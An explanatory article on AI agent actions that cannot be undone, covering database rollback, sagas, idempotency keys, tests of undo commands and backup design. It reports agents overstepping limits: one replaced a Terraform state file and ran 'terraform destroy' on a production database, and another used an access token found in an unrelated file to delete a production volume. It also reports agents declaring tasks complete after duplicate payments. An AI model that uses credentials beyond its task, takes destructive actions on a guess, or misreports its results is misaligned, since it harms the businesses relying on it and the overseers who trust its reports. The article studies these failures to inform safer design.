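# Agent actions that cannot be undone

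## What undoing an action requires

An AI agent is an AI system that acts through tools. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), by the AI company Anthropic, lists running code, calling online services and sending messages among the things these tools allow, and treats the tool call as the building block of everything an agent does. A tool call is one request to a tool together with its arguments, such as the name of an email tool with an address, a subject line and a text. Most tool calls only read something or make a change that is easy to reverse. Anthropic had its model Claude classify a random sample of nearly a million tool calls from customers' traffic, and 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Anthropic could not tell which of the actions were real and which were simulations. The figure also depends on what counts as undoing, and people use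 that word for at least three different things.

### Restoration, compensation, revocation

Restoration, which engineers also call rollback, puts the affected state back exactly as it was before the action. The undo command in a word processor does this. The program keeps a journal of every change along with the old values and steps backwards through it, as the database researcher Jim Gray explained in *A Conversation with Jim Gray*, an interview in the programming magazine Dr. Dobb's.

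Compensation is a further action that offsets the earlier one and leaves a trace or a cost. For example, when a shop refunds a purchase, the customer gets the money back, but the bank statement shows two entries instead of none, and somebody has paid for the return postage.

Revocation makes something that was leaked or granted useless from then on, but it doesn't remove existing copies. When someone loses a house key and changes the lock, the old key still exists but no longer opens the door. If a stranger has already used the key to get in, changing the lock doesn't undo that.

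An action is irreversible when the available means can neither undo its relevant effects nor adequately compensate for them. Many disagreements about whether an action is reversible are about which means are available, which effects are relevant, or what compensation is adequate.

### Gray's three kinds of action

Jim Gray's 1981 paper *The Transaction Concept* addressed this problem for databases, long before AI agents. A transaction is a group of actions that either all take effect or all fail to. A bank transfer, for example, debits one account and credits another, and if the machine crashes between the two, the system has to undo the debit. Recovery therefore depends on which actions the system can undo, and Gray classified actions on that basis.

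Unprotected actions need no undoing. Operations on temporary files are an example, because the contents of those files don't matter after the transaction fails. Protected actions are those that the system can undo, and must undo if the transaction fails. Ordinary database operations are the standard example. Real actions are those that nobody can undo. Gray's examples were operations on physical devices, "cash dispensers and airplane wings", and the commitment of a transaction, when the system declares it complete.

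A log makes an action protected. For each change, the system records the object, its old value and its new value, and it undoes the transaction by working back through these entries. Gray found the first log in Greek myth. Theseus unrolled a ball of string on the way into the Labyrinth, killed the Minotaur and followed the string back out. The string let him undo going in but not the killing, because, as Gray put it, "the Minotaur was not a protected object".

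*Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) splits the state of a running agent into its context and beliefs, which software can always restore to an earlier point, and the world outside, which may not be restorable. Suppose an agent pays an invoice and its operator then resets it to a checkpoint from a minute before the payment. The reset erases the agent's memory of the payment but does not return the money, so the agent may well pay again. Engineers who work on crash recovery have long called the part that a reset does not restore the "outside world", which *A Survey of Rollback-Recovery Protocols in Message-Passing Systems* defines as all the input and output devices that cannot roll back.

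Gray suggested two ways to handle real actions. The first was to hold the action in the system's log and perform it only after the transaction commits, so that a cash dispenser pays out after everything else has succeeded. The second was to compensate for the action with another transaction. If a company underpays a worker, it leaves the original payment in the records and runs another transaction for the difference. Accountants had worked this way since the time of clay tablets, annotating errors and adding compensating entries instead of altering the books. A cancelled trip is harder because the airline, the car rental company and the hotel each treat their own booking as complete. The travel agent cannot abort those bookings alone and has to cancel them. Database researchers later developed this approach under the name of sagas. Gray conceded that, if all else failed, a compensating transaction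 might just send a human the message "Help, I can't handle this".

Compensation has limits. In the Dr. Dobb's interview, Gray gave three more examples of real actions: drilling a hole in a piece of metal, firing a missile and handing someone a dollar bill. The giver can ask for the dollar back, but asking is a new action and the holder can refuse. The metalworker can buy another sheet. It is unclear what would compensate for firing the missile.

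### Three requirements for exact restoration

Gray's scheme takes for granted that the log exists and that the system may act on it. For an agent working in other people's software neither is certain. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, which proposes a five-class scale for agents' tool calls from R0 (no effect) to R4 (irreversible), state what exact restoration needs:

1. A full record of the prior state exists, either in a version history that the actor can reach or in a copy made before the action.
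2. The actor already has the authority to write that state back, without another person's intervention.
3. No outside party has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

An audit log may satisfy the first requirement and neither of the others.

An agent that rewrites a paragraph in a private file has a record of the old text if the editor keeps old versions or the agent saved a copy first. An agent allowed to edit the file is normally also allowed to change it back, and nobody else has seen the new version. The agent can then restore the file exactly, as in the four simple file edits that Waghmare and Sufi first tested. But without a saved version, the first requirement is not met because there is no record of the old text. And if the file holds settings that a server loads at every change, the server will have acted on the new version before the agent can restore the old one.

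More can go wrong when the agent deletes a shared file. Some storage services keep deleted files for a while and some do not. Even if a backup exists, the agent may have permission to delete files but not to restore them, in which case an administrator has to step in and the second requirement fails. Meanwhile, colleagues may find the file missing and start again from an old draft. Restoring the file then creates two competing versions and does not recover the time they spent. A deletion that meets all three requirements at first can therefore fail one a few hours later.

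An email to someone outside the organisation fails different requirements. The prior state is easy to record, since it was a mailbox without the message. But once the message arrives, the sender has no authority over the recipient's mailbox, and once the recipient reads it, the third requirement is no longer met either. Waghmare and Sufi therefore class the intended delivery of content to outsiders as irreversible, even where someone can still delete the stored message.

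Zhai and colleagues disagree, listing a sent email followed by a correction as an action that an agent can compensate for. *Task-State Governance* (2026), which describes a system for agents that operate graphical interfaces, classifies a mistaken notification followed by a cancellation message the same way. The dispute is mostly about what outcome the user will accept. Zhai and colleagues require only that the final state be acceptable under the user's revised instructions. A prompt correction is enough if the email gave the wrong time for a meeting, but no correction is enough if it sent one client's contract to another client. A single label for every "send email" action, whether compensable or not, will therefore be wrong in one of these cases.

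### Reversible for whom, and at what cost

Reversibility depends first on who is acting. A deletion may be reversible for an administrator with access to the backups but irreversible for an agent without it, so Waghmare and Sufi judge each action by the authority and recovery tools the actor already has. Small differences between tools can matter. When Waghmare and Sufi closed and reopened browser tabs containing unsaved text, the Chromium and Firefox setups they tested restored text in a plain text box, but the Safari setup did not. None of the three restored unsaved text in a rich-text editor.

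Whether an action has been undone also depends on what counts as the affected state. Waghmare and Sufi had a tool create a table in SQLite, a small database program, and then removed the table. In the simplest case, this returned the database to its earlier state. With automatic numbering switched on, it left behind an empty internal table, which few people would mind. In a third, worse case, another user had added a row to the new table before it was removed, so returning the database to its exact original state also deleted that user's row.

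Files behave the same way. The researchers had an agent edit a file and a second writer edit a different paragraph, then restored the original file. This erased the second writer's work in all four variants they tried. A three-way merge, which compares the original, the agent's version and the current version, removed the agent's edit and kept the later one. When both edits fell on the same line, the merge stopped without changing the file. Undoing a mistake and keeping the legitimate work done since are separate goals, and a check that only compares the result with the starting state will not detect the loss of later work. An interface can at least show users the limits of a rollback. The rollback dialog in *Task-State Governance* marks the effects that the system cannot compensate automatically, to prevent an "illusion of complete reversibility".

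The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2008) points out in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* that any act is irreversible if described narrowly enough, because time runs in one direction. Someone who plays tennis this afternoon instead of working can never get that working afternoon back. Although true, this doesn't help anyone decide what an agent may do. Zhai and colleagues accordingly exclude the computation and clock time an agent has used from their model, since no rollback could recover them.

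A mistake also usually gets harder to undo the longer it stands, so designers can build in an undo window, a limited period in which someone can still cancel or restore. For *Undo for Operators*, Brown and Patterson (2003) built an email store that an operator could rewind to the point before a mistake, repair, and roll forward by replaying what users had done since. One mistake they considered was a faulty configuration that rejects good mail. Normally the sender gets a notice of failure and acts on it, perhaps by phoning, and a late delivery would then only cause confusion. The system therefore held back the final notice, typically for four hours, and meanwhile told the sender that delivery had failed but that it would keep trying. An operator who fixed the fault in time could still get the mail delivered. This is Gray's waiting strategy again, because the window only postpones a real action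 and cannot reverse one. When a repair altered or removed messages that users had already read, the system could only leave an explanatory note in the mailbox.

Whether an action can be undone also depends on cost. Sunstein suggests that reversibility may be a continuum, and that the useful question is how much it would cost to reverse an effect. People can replant even a lost forest, given enough money and time. Some effects, such as a death, cannot be reversed at any price. But Zhai and colleagues also count an action as irreversible when compensation exists at a prohibitive cost, and a cost that is prohibitive for a student may be trivial for a bank. The philosopher Neil Manson (2007) separated thermodynamic, medical and economic senses of "irreversible" and asked whether each merely describes or also evaluates. Calling an agent's action irreversible usually partly describes it and partly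 evaluates it.

### Severity is a separate question

Whether an action can be undone is separate from how much harm it does. An agent can't recall an email telling a colleague "running five minutes late", but nobody will mind. An agent that books a conference venue for twenty thousand dollars may have until Friday to cancel free of charge. Sunstein gives the example of a wisdom tooth, whose loss is permanent but calls for no special precautions. In American courts, a plaintiff who wants a preliminary injunction must show that irreparable harm will probably occur, and on Sunstein's account the harm must also be serious. Anthropic likewise scored the riskiness of tool calls separately from reversibility, on a scale from 1 to 10. Automatically sending meeting reminders averaged 1.7, although a delivered reminder is as hard to recall as any other message. Conversely, an action can do serious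 damage before someone compensates for it in full.

Irreversibility can make a bad effect worse by making it last, but Sunstein argues that it also matters for another reason, drawing on a 1974 argument by the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher. Suppose an authority must either preserve a redwood forest or open it to logging, and does not yet know which is worth more. If better information is coming, preservation has extra value because the authority can still log later, whereas it cannot undo logging. Economists call this option value. It does not always justify caution, because waiting can also lose opportunities. An agent that pauses for approval, for example, may miss a one-day offer.

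A user may change the instructions while an agent is still working. Zhai and colleagues show that if the agent has already taken an irreversible action that conflicts with the new instructions, it can no longer satisfy them in full. The proof is short and follows almost directly from their definitions. Even a more capable model cannot unsend a delivered email, so any improvement has to come from tools that can undo actions or from plans that leave the irreversible steps until last.

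### Why undo fails

The obstacles differ in kind, and a single action can meet several of them.

- Nobody kept a copy of the earlier state.
- The actor has lost control of the thing it changed, as a sender does when a message reaches someone else's mailbox.
- Other people have learned something, and no command can make them forget it.
- The rules of a payment system or a ledger make a transfer final after a certain point, mistaken or not.
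- Another party has gained a right, for instance by accepting an offer, and can insist on keeping it.
- Matter has changed, like the metal in which Gray's drill has left a hole.

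## Compensation and rollback in distributed systems

Databases have probably the most dependable undo in computing, and it works because one system controls the old values, the current data and everyone's access to them. Suppose account A holds $300, account B holds $50, and a program transfers $100 from A to B. The database goes through five steps:

1. It locks both accounts, so that no other transaction can read or change them.
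2. It writes the old and new balances to a log on disk: 300 and 200 for A, 50 and 150 for B.
3. It changes the balances themselves.
4. It appends a commit record to the log.
5. It releases the locks.

The log entries have to reach the disk before the changed balances do, as Lindsay explains in *Jim Gray at IBM* (2008). If the machine crashes before step 4, the restarted system finds no commit record and puts the old balances back. If it crashes later, the system uses the new values in the log to finish any change that had not reached the disk. Whether the transfer takes effect therefore depends on a single write, the commit record. Similarly, before SQLite changes a database file, it copies the parts it is about to overwrite into a separate journal file, from which it can rebuild the original. A crash can also interrupt the recovery itself, so Gray required that repeating an undo be harmless.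 Typically the system compares version numbers and skips whatever it has already undone.

The database needs the locks as well as the log. Suppose the owner of account B sees the $150 and spends $120 of it before the transfer fails. Reversing the transfer would also mean reversing the purchase, which may already have committed. Databases therefore hide a transaction's changes from other transactions until it commits, a property called isolation. Isolation meets the requirement that no outside party has seen or acted on the changed state.

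A transaction can be rolled back only until it commits, which can happen before an agent can request a rollback. Waghmare and Sufi tested a tool that agents use to update a SQLite database. Each update committed before the tool returned, so a later rollback command had no open transaction to undo.

### Tasks that span several owners

Several databases can still commit together if they all follow the two-phase commit protocol, which Gray compared to a wedding. A coordinator asks each participant whether it is ready to commit. A participant that answers yes can no longer abort on its own. If all of them answer yes, the coordinator tells them to commit, and if any refuses, they all abort.

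Two-phase commit is hard to arrange between separate companies. A participant that has agreed to commit must wait for the coordinator's decision, even if the coordinator has crashed. Chang and Geng (2025) decided against two-phase commit for *SagaLLM*, a system that adapts database recovery to AI agents, because of this risk of blocking and the extra coordination. An airline would also have to hold a seat while another company's software looked for a hotel, and it has little reason to agree to that.

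Long tasks are a problem even inside one company. In 1981, by Gray's account, the largest airlines and banks had about 10,000 terminals but only about 100 transactions running at any instant, each finished within a second or two. But a travel booking can stay open for days. The longer transactions hold locks, the more often they deadlock, meaning that two of them each wait for the other. Gray estimated that deadlocks increase with the square of the number of transactions running at once and with the fourth power of their size. By that estimate, going from 100 open transactions to 10,000 would multiply deadlocks by 10,000, and the larger size of each transaction would increase them further.

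Gray proposed letting long transactions release their locks early, accepting that others would see unfinished work. Undoing a transaction then has to preserve changes others have made since. Suppose an account holds $100, a long transaction adds $50, another customer adds $20, and the long transaction fails. Restoring the old balance of $100 would erase the other customer's deposit. If the log records the change instead of the old balance, the system can subtract $50, leaving the correct balance of $120. This works because additions and subtractions give the same result in any order. Gray did not know how widely the method would apply, and there is no obvious equivalent of subtraction for changes to a paragraph of text or a hotel booking.

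### Sagas

*Sagas* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) proposed breaking a long transaction into a sequence of short ones, T1 to Tn. Each step commits on its own and releases its locks. Every step except the last has a compensating transaction, C1 to Cn−1. The system guarantees that either all the steps complete or compensating transactions run to "amend a partial execution".

If step Tj fails, the database rolls back that step in the ordinary way, because it has not committed. The system then runs the compensations Cj−1, Cj−2 and so on down to C1. For a saga of four steps that fails at the third, the history is T1, T2, C2, C1. The last step needs no compensation because the saga is over once it commits.

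"Amend" is accurate because a compensation does not restore the old state. Chrysanthis and Ramamritham (1992) point out in *ACTA* that the steps of one saga can interleave in any way with those of another, and that each step can commit long before its own saga does. Other people therefore see the intermediate states and act on them. A customer who finds a flight full and buys a ticket elsewhere gains nothing when a saga later cancels its booking and frees the seat. arc42's *Saga pattern*, a guide for software architects, accordingly describes a failed saga as compensated and never as rolled back.

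For a worked example, take a travel agency that pays suppliers from an account holding $5,000 and charges the traveller's card at the end.

| Step | Agency's account afterwards | Effect on others |
|---|---|---|
| T1: book the flight for $600 | $4,400 | The airline has one seat fewer to sell |
| T2: book the hotel for $400 | $4,000 | The hotel emails the traveller a confirmation |
| T3: charge the card $1,000 | $4,000 | The bank declines the charge |
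| C2: cancel the hotel for a $40 fee | $4,360 | The confirmation stays in the traveller's inbox |
| C1: cancel the flight for a $100 fee | $4,860 | The airline can sell the seat again |

The saga's guarantee has held, but the agency has lost $140 and the traveller has a confirmation for a room that is not reserved. The agency can send a second email, but that will not help much if the traveller has already turned down another hotel.

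Compensations can also fail. Chrysanthis and Ramamritham define a rule for compensating transactions that requires one transaction to commit if another aborts. A database can enforce this rule on its own records, but a travel agency cannot enforce it on a hotel whose booking system is down. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) stresses that a compensation is a separate operation with its own permissions, dependencies and failures. An agent may have permission to book but not to cancel. Some compensations also repair very little. Lindsay's suggestion for a fired missile is to "debit quantity on hand and send apologies".

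### The step that cannot be compensated goes last

The order of the steps determines how much a failure costs. If the flight in the example were non-refundable, the declined card would cost the agency $640 instead of $140. The agency would do better to reserve the hotel first, then charge the card, and buy the ticket last. If the airline had no seats left, the agency would have to refund the card and pay the $40 hotel fee, but it would not have bought a ticket that the customer hadn't paid for.

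arc42 divides the steps of a saga into three groups. Steps that have a compensation come first. Then comes the pivot, after which the saga can only go forward. Any steps after the pivot must be ones that the system can repeat until they succeed. The confirmation email belongs there, since the software can keep trying until the mail server accepts it, and by then the trip is certain.

The rule fully protects a plan with only one step that cannot be compensated. When a flight and a hotel are both non-refundable, whichever is booked first is wasted if the other booking fails, unless one of the suppliers offers a temporary hold.

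*Cordon* (2026), a transaction system for agents, applies the same idea by holding back all outside effects until the agent's work has passed its checks. Until then, the system can discard everything. It offers true rollback only for local state and leaves effects already released to compensation or audit. Like Gray's postponement of real actions, this works only if the agent can continue without the result. An agent that needs a supplier's answer to plan its next step has to send the question before its work has passed the checks.

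### Agents that compensate for their own actions

In a conventional saga, a programmer writes each compensation in advance. With SagaLLM, Chang and Geng wanted language-model agents to plan the task and recover from failures during it. Their main example is a trip from San Francisco to Berlin and Cologne with five bookings: a flight out, a hotel in Berlin, a train, a hotel in Cologne and a flight back. If the return flight fails, the system cancels the other four under each supplier's rules and fees, then replans the affected part of the trip. SagaLLM stores confirmation numbers, cancellation deadlines and a graph of the dependencies between bookings outside the model, because a model can lose track of earlier steps in a long task. Separate agents check the results.

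In March 2025 Chang and Geng tested models that newer ones have since surpassed on four scheduling puzzles. In one, a driver called Pat has to fetch two friends from Boston airport before a wedding, and at 1 pm an accident triples travel times around the airport. DeepSeek R1 planned for Pat to set off for the airport after 1 pm, although under the original schedule Pat had arrived there at 12:40. A recovery plan built on a wrong history will compensate for the wrong things, so the puzzles support keeping a record outside the model. Because they involved no real bookings, they are not evidence that the cancellations would work.

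It is also unclear who should choose the compensation. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) objects that SagaLLM relies on prompts to find the compensating operation for each tool, and that a model may hallucinate one. RAC instead works from a log, while POLAR searches for a way to reverse a call's effects before letting it run. *Agent libOS* (2026) records how far each action can be rolled back but does not compensate for anything at the outside provider, and it treats any compensation as a new action that needs its own authorisation. Rollback mechanisms are still rare in this field. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memory and state over time, found one in only 27 of the 435 works it coded.

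### How well undo commands work

Many tools that agents use have a function called undo, restore or reset. Waghmare and Sufi tested several of these on small synthetic files, databases and web pages. In the file tests, restoring the original erased a colleague's later work, while a three-way merge preserved it. They also tried a more cautious rule, which restores the file only if nobody has changed it since the agent did. This rule never destroyed later work, but whenever there was any, it left the agent's mistake in place for someone else to fix.

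The researchers also tested Git, the program most software developers use to track versions of their code. A commit in Git saves a version of the project, and a soft reset moves the project's history back to an earlier commit without changing the working files. After an ordinary commit, the soft reset restored everything the researchers measured. When the agent had committed in the middle of a merge, which combines two lines of work, the reset left the history, the files and the list of changes prepared for the next commit as they were before the commit, but it did not restore the markers recording that a merge was under way. A developer who then commits again may get the right files with no record of the second line of work.

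The command "go back one commit" counts back from the latest commit, even if someone other than the agent made it. When a second contributor had committed after the agent, the command removed the contributor's commit from the history and left the agent's in place, although the contributor's file remained on disk. A check prevented this by comparing the latest commit with the agent's own and refusing to undo when they differed.

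The database experiments, in which dropping a new table had also erased another user's row, suggest a better design. For changes to existing rows, the researchers saved the old value and wrote a conditional reversal, which changes the row back only if it still holds the value the agent wrote. This restored the agent's row and left later changes to other rows alone. If someone had since changed the same row, the reversal did nothing. The condition serves part of the purpose of a lock before a commit, because it limits the undo to what the agent changed.

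Closing a browser tab has no single answer. Waghmare and Sufi typed drafts into pages that stored them in different ways, closed the tab and tried several routes back:

| How the page kept the draft | Page opened again, all three browsers | Closed tab restored, Chromium and Firefox | Closed tab restored, Safari | Browser restarted, Chromium and Firefox |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text box, nothing saved | Empty | Full draft | Empty | Empty |
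| Plain text box, saved for the session only | Empty | Full draft | Empty | Empty |
| Plain text box, autosaved at every change | Full draft | Full draft | Full draft | Full draft |
| Plain text box, saved after the first edit only | First edit | Full draft | First edit | First edit |
| Rich-text editor, nothing saved | Empty | Empty | Empty | Not tested |

Only autosave worked by every route in the table, and even an autosaved draft did not reappear when the researchers opened the page in a fresh browser profile. An agent that sees only a command named "close tab" cannot tell which row of the table applies. The researchers ran the browsers under different conditions, controlling Safari through its ordinary desktop windows, so the test conditions may account for some of the differences between browsers.

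All of these cases were hand-picked, and the writers took turns in each. They show that particular undo commands can fail, but not how often they fail in ordinary use. They also don't cover the harder situation in which somebody edits the file while the undo is running.

### Payments repeated after a checkpoint

A saga needs an accurate record of which steps have committed, and an agent can lose that record. Many agent frameworks save checkpoints so that an operator, or the framework itself after a crash, can restore the agent to an earlier point, but this does not undo what the agent has since done in the outside world.

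*ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to send $500 to Bob. The agent makes up a reference number and the bank pays. Then another service returns a malformed reply, the agent crashes, and the framework restores the checkpoint from just before the transfer. The agent pays again, and Bob receives $1,000. In tests with a simulated bank, this happened in all ten trials with a restore and in none of the ten without one. The researchers also found that users of all 12 major agent frameworks they examined had reported similar problems, such as resent emails and repeated charges. None of the frameworks guaranteed that a tool call would take effect exactly once.

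The usual protection against repeated requests is an idempotency key. An operation is idempotent if doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once. Setting a thermostat to 20 degrees is idempotent, but turning it up by two degrees or paying $500 is not. To make a payment safe to repeat, the client attaches a unique string to the request. The server carries out the payment and stores the string with the result. If another request arrives with the same string, the server returns the stored result instead of paying again. Gray's system did much the same in 1981, numbering postponed actions so that it could discard duplicates during recovery.

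The simulated bank checked reference numbers, but it paid twice because the restored agent had written a new one. A conventional program can repeat a request exactly, but a language model writes it anew each time, and rounding differences in the hardware can change the wording even at settings meant to remove randomness. The reference number therefore has to be stored somewhere the restore doesn't affect, for example in a separate program that assigns one number to each invoice. Zheng and colleagues propose keeping a log outside the agent. If the restored agent repeats a payment, it gets back the recorded answer. If it tries something different, such as paying a new recipient, the call stops until someone explicitly starts a new branch of the task. They have not yet tested this design, and the second language model it uses to compare calls could make mistakes.

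Agents can also repeat an action when no checkpoint is involved, because a request times out. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, ran nine recent models through tasks on six simulated services, injecting faults and counting every effect that occurred. When an action had gone through and only the reply was lost, the six strongest models checked first and duplicated the action in 0.5% of cases. When the request was still on its way, they duplicated the action in 56% of cases.

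Li proves that checking cannot solve the second problem. When a request times out, it may have vanished, or it may still arrive ten minutes later. In both cases, the agent looks for the payment and finds nothing. If it never resends, the bill goes unpaid in the first case, and if it resends within those ten minutes, it pays twice in the second. The agent can wait and then check safely only if there is a known limit on how long a request can be in transit. In one test, every delayed request arrived after 90 seconds, and a two-minute wait gave the right result 99% of the time. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, even an hour's wait gave the right result only 84% of the time.

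Agents duplicated 13% of actions on services where they had no way to check, compared with roughly 30% where they could check but had no key. The rate was lower without a check because agents then usually asked a human operator. When they could check, an empty search result seems to have given them false confidence.

Keys helped much more than waiting. When Li let every action accept a key, the agents used them in 98% of episodes and duplicates fell from 28% to 4%. In every remaining duplicate, the agent had left the key off the first attempt or changed it for the second, for instance by appending "-retry1". This resembles what went wrong after the restored checkpoint, although Li did not test restores. Li counted a double charge as a duplicate even if the agent later refunded it. In 90% of the episodes with a duplicate, the agent reported the task as completed, so a person reading the report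 would have had no reason to arrange a refund.

An idempotency key prevents a duplicate payment but can't reverse a mistaken one. *Tracking State Footprints* (2026) observes that after a mistaken payment, the software managing the agent has only the key and a compensating action to work with. It proposes that outside services accept an identifier for the agent's whole task, pass it on to any services they call, and revert everything done under it on request. Banks, airlines and hotels would have to agree to build this, and each could revert only its own records.

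## Deleted data and the backups deleted with it

A database cannot roll back a deletion once it has committed, so recovery depends on finding another copy or whatever remains on the disk. On an ordinary disk, deleting a file only removes its directory entry and marks its space as free. Forensic software can often read the contents until something overwrites them. This is unreliable, though, because a busy server may soon reuse the space, and a cloud customer normally has no access to the provider's disks.

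### Copies that outlast a deletion

A trash folder is a familiar example of soft delete, the engineering term for deletion designed to be reversible. *Principles for ransomware-resistant cloud backups* (2024), from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, describes a system that marks data as inaccessible and behaves as if the data were gone, but can still recover them for a limited time.

A snapshot preserves the state of a whole disk or database at one moment. Railway, a company that hosts applications and databases, keeps each database on a disk-like volume and can take snapshots of it on a schedule. Railway's *Backups* lists retention periods of 6 days for daily snapshots, 27 days for weekly ones and 89 days for monthly ones. If an agent deletes some customer records and nobody notices for two weeks, every remaining daily snapshot will have been taken after the deletion. The owner then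 has to go back to a weekly snapshot, which may have been taken several days before the deletion.

An archived change log preserves the changes made between snapshots. If the last snapshot dates from 2 am and the deletion from 5 pm, restoring the snapshot alone would lose fifteen hours of work. With the log, the database can start from the snapshot and repeat every change up to 4:59 pm. Railway's *Back Up and Restore Postgres* describes a version that builds the result as a second database next to the first, so the owner can copy back the missing rows without discarding what others have written since. But the log has to be running before the deletion happens.

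The owner can also export the data to a file and store it anywhere. Wiping a Railway volume deletes its snapshots too, and Railway warns that if someone deletes the volume or the whole project, only exports kept elsewhere survive.

A deletion can be undone only while a copy exists that the credential used for the deletion cannot reach. The NCSC wrote its guidance with ransomware in mind, because attackers deliberately destroy backups to force victims to pay. An agent with a broad credential can destroy them by mistake. The NCSC suggests that a backup service refuse all deletions before an agreed date, or delay them and raise an alert. Customer accounts, including those used by software, should not be able to delete anything from the soft-delete store. Exceptional requests should go through a separate channel that the customer and the service have agreed on in advance.

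### DataTalks.Club, February 2026

Alexey Grigorev ran the DataTalks.Club course platform, which held two and a half years of homework, projects and leaderboard entries. On the evening of 26 February 2026, he was using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to move a different website to Amazon Web Services (AWS). He later described the night in *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, on alexeyondata.

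Both sites used Terraform, a program that creates and removes cloud infrastructure and lists what it has created in a state file. Claude had advised keeping the two sites separate, but Grigorev combined them to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month. The deletion then came about in four steps:

1. Grigorev had changed computers and left the state file on the old one. Terraform therefore found no record of any infrastructure and started creating everything again.
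2. Grigorev stopped it and told the agent to delete only the new duplicates.
3. Meanwhile, Grigorev copied the old Terraform folder to the new computer so that the agent could compare the two. The agent unpacked it and replaced the current state file with the old one, which listed the production platform. Grigorev didn't notice.
4. The agent announced that it would run the command "terraform destroy", which would be simpler than deleting the duplicates piece by piece. Grigorev let it, and the command removed everything in the state file, including the production database.

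Grigorev could see in the event log that AWS had made a backup at 2 am, but he couldn't open it. According to AWS's *Deleting a DB instance*, deleting a database also deletes its automated backups in the same region, unless the customer chooses to keep them. AWS keeps snapshots that the customer took by hand, a final snapshot if the customer asked for one, and copies in other regions. Terraform deletes the automated backups by default, as engineers at the software company GitLab pointed out in *Turn off delete_automated_backups on RDS instances*, so a single command could remove both a database and its automated backups.

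Around midnight Grigorev bought a higher level of support, adding about 10% to the monthly bill. AWS's staff found a snapshot on their side that Grigorev's console did not show, and restored it exactly 24 hours after the deletion. One of the tables held 1,943,200 rows. Before the recovery, Grigorev had been planning for a permanent loss, expecting to be able to reconstruct only part of the course then running.

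AWS tells customers that they cannot recover automated backups deleted in this way. It also advises anyone who has deleted a database by accident to contact support immediately, because recovery might be possible for up to six days. Only AWS could reverse the deletion, and Grigorev could not rely on it to do so.

Grigorev now keeps backups that Terraform does not manage. Every night, a script builds a fresh database from the latest backup and runs a query on it to check that the backup works. Grigorev also switched on deletion protection, a setting that blocks deletion until someone turns it off. An agent with enough authority could still turn it off, so the setting mainly guards against accidents. Grigorev's agent no longer runs Terraform commands.

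### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage bookings. On Friday 24 April 2026, its founder, Jer Crane, was using the coding tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, for a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing. Crane writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent ran into a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a Railway volume. The agent found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to send the deletion request to Railway's API. The volume held the production database, and the deletion took nine seconds. When asked afterwards, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging.

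The snapshots were on the same volume, and the most recent backup Crane could still use was three months old. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars that the rental companies had no record of. Crane spent the day helping the companies reconstruct bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. Some newer customers were missing from the restored database, although the payment provider was still billing them.

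Crane had created the token to manage web addresses, did not know it could also delete volumes, and complained that Railway's tokens could not be limited to particular operations or environments. Giving Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab wrote that tokens limited to a single project did exist, but the setup process had not made the choice clear, and Crane's token had access to the whole account. Volumes deleted through Railway's dashboard stayed recoverable for 48 hours, but the programming interface deleted them immediately.

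Railway recovered the data from its "disaster backups". It keeps these at another site in case of hardware failure or the loss of a data centre, whether or not the customer has set up backups. PocketOS had its data back two days later, as Mallett (2026) reported in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database*. Railway then extended the 48-hour delay to deletions through the programming interface and delayed the deletion of the customer's backups as well.

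Another customer did not get the same result. On 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, that customer had removed the wrong production volume through the same interface and asked for help in the forum thread *Postgress volume lost* (antjanlaban, 2026). A Railway employee answered that the deletion was immediate and permanent. The employee did not offer a disaster backup, though Abdelwahab later said Railway kept them for everyone.

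After the PocketOS recovery, another customer, docrocket-mad, deleted all the tables in a production database with a database command and asked for the same rescue in the thread *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*. According to the reply marked as the solution, PocketOS had lost a volume, whereas this customer's volume was intact and a valid command had deleted the tables. Railway's safeguards did not cover that case. The customer had saved the database's raw files before any restart and was trying to recover the tables from the change log.

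### Scripted mistakes on four databases

In both incidents, as in the 2025 Replit incident, a layer that the agent could not reach saved the data. Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026) point out this pattern in *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, then study the layer underneath, the database engine. They develop LibreDB Studio, an open-source database tool, and disclose that one possible result would have favoured its design. They registered their hypotheses and methods before collecting data.

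The researchers built a fictional online shop with production and staging data, and marked every fiftieth production record as protected. They counted a loss as permanent when protected records were missing or wrongly altered and the database engine's recovery tools could not restore them.

In the first part, which involved no AI model, a script made 22 typical mistakes on PostgreSQL, MySQL, MariaDB and SQLite, such as dropping tables, deleting or changing every row, and running a staging cleanup against production. One of the 22, a delayed deletion, did not apply to these engines. With no backup prepared, PostgreSQL permanently lost protected rows in 17 of 21 cases, MySQL and MariaDB in 18 of 21, and SQLite in 15 of 17.

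The four engines differed on only one mistake. The script opened a transaction, dropped a table and then tried to roll back. PostgreSQL and SQLite restored the table. MySQL and MariaDB commit automatically before they drop a table, so the rollback could not restore it.

The researchers then repeated the mistakes after setting up a minimum backup with each vendor's documented tools. This was a full copy plus a change log on the three server databases, and a copy of the file on SQLite. Restoring these backups undid every loss of protected rows. This confirms that the documented recipes work, but the test was easy because the researchers made each backup just before the mistake, with no legitimate changes in between. In ordinary use, restoring the SQLite copy would also lose everything written after the copy was made.

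One effect of the mistake survived the restore on MySQL and MariaDB. If the mistake had created an administrator account, the account remained, because the backup covered only the shop's databases. On PostgreSQL, the restore covered the whole server and removed the account. Someone who restores a database after an agent's mistake may therefore still have to check who has access to it.

### Agents on nine databases

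In the second part, language models worked on nine database engines in 9,468 trials. Each agent had up to 15 turns to run commands, list the tables and write a final report. The prompts did not mention the hazards. In one, the agent was told that the disk was 95% full and asked to reduce usage at once. In another, it was given the five tables that the shop's application used and asked to remove everything else, which included a backup of the orders stored next to them.

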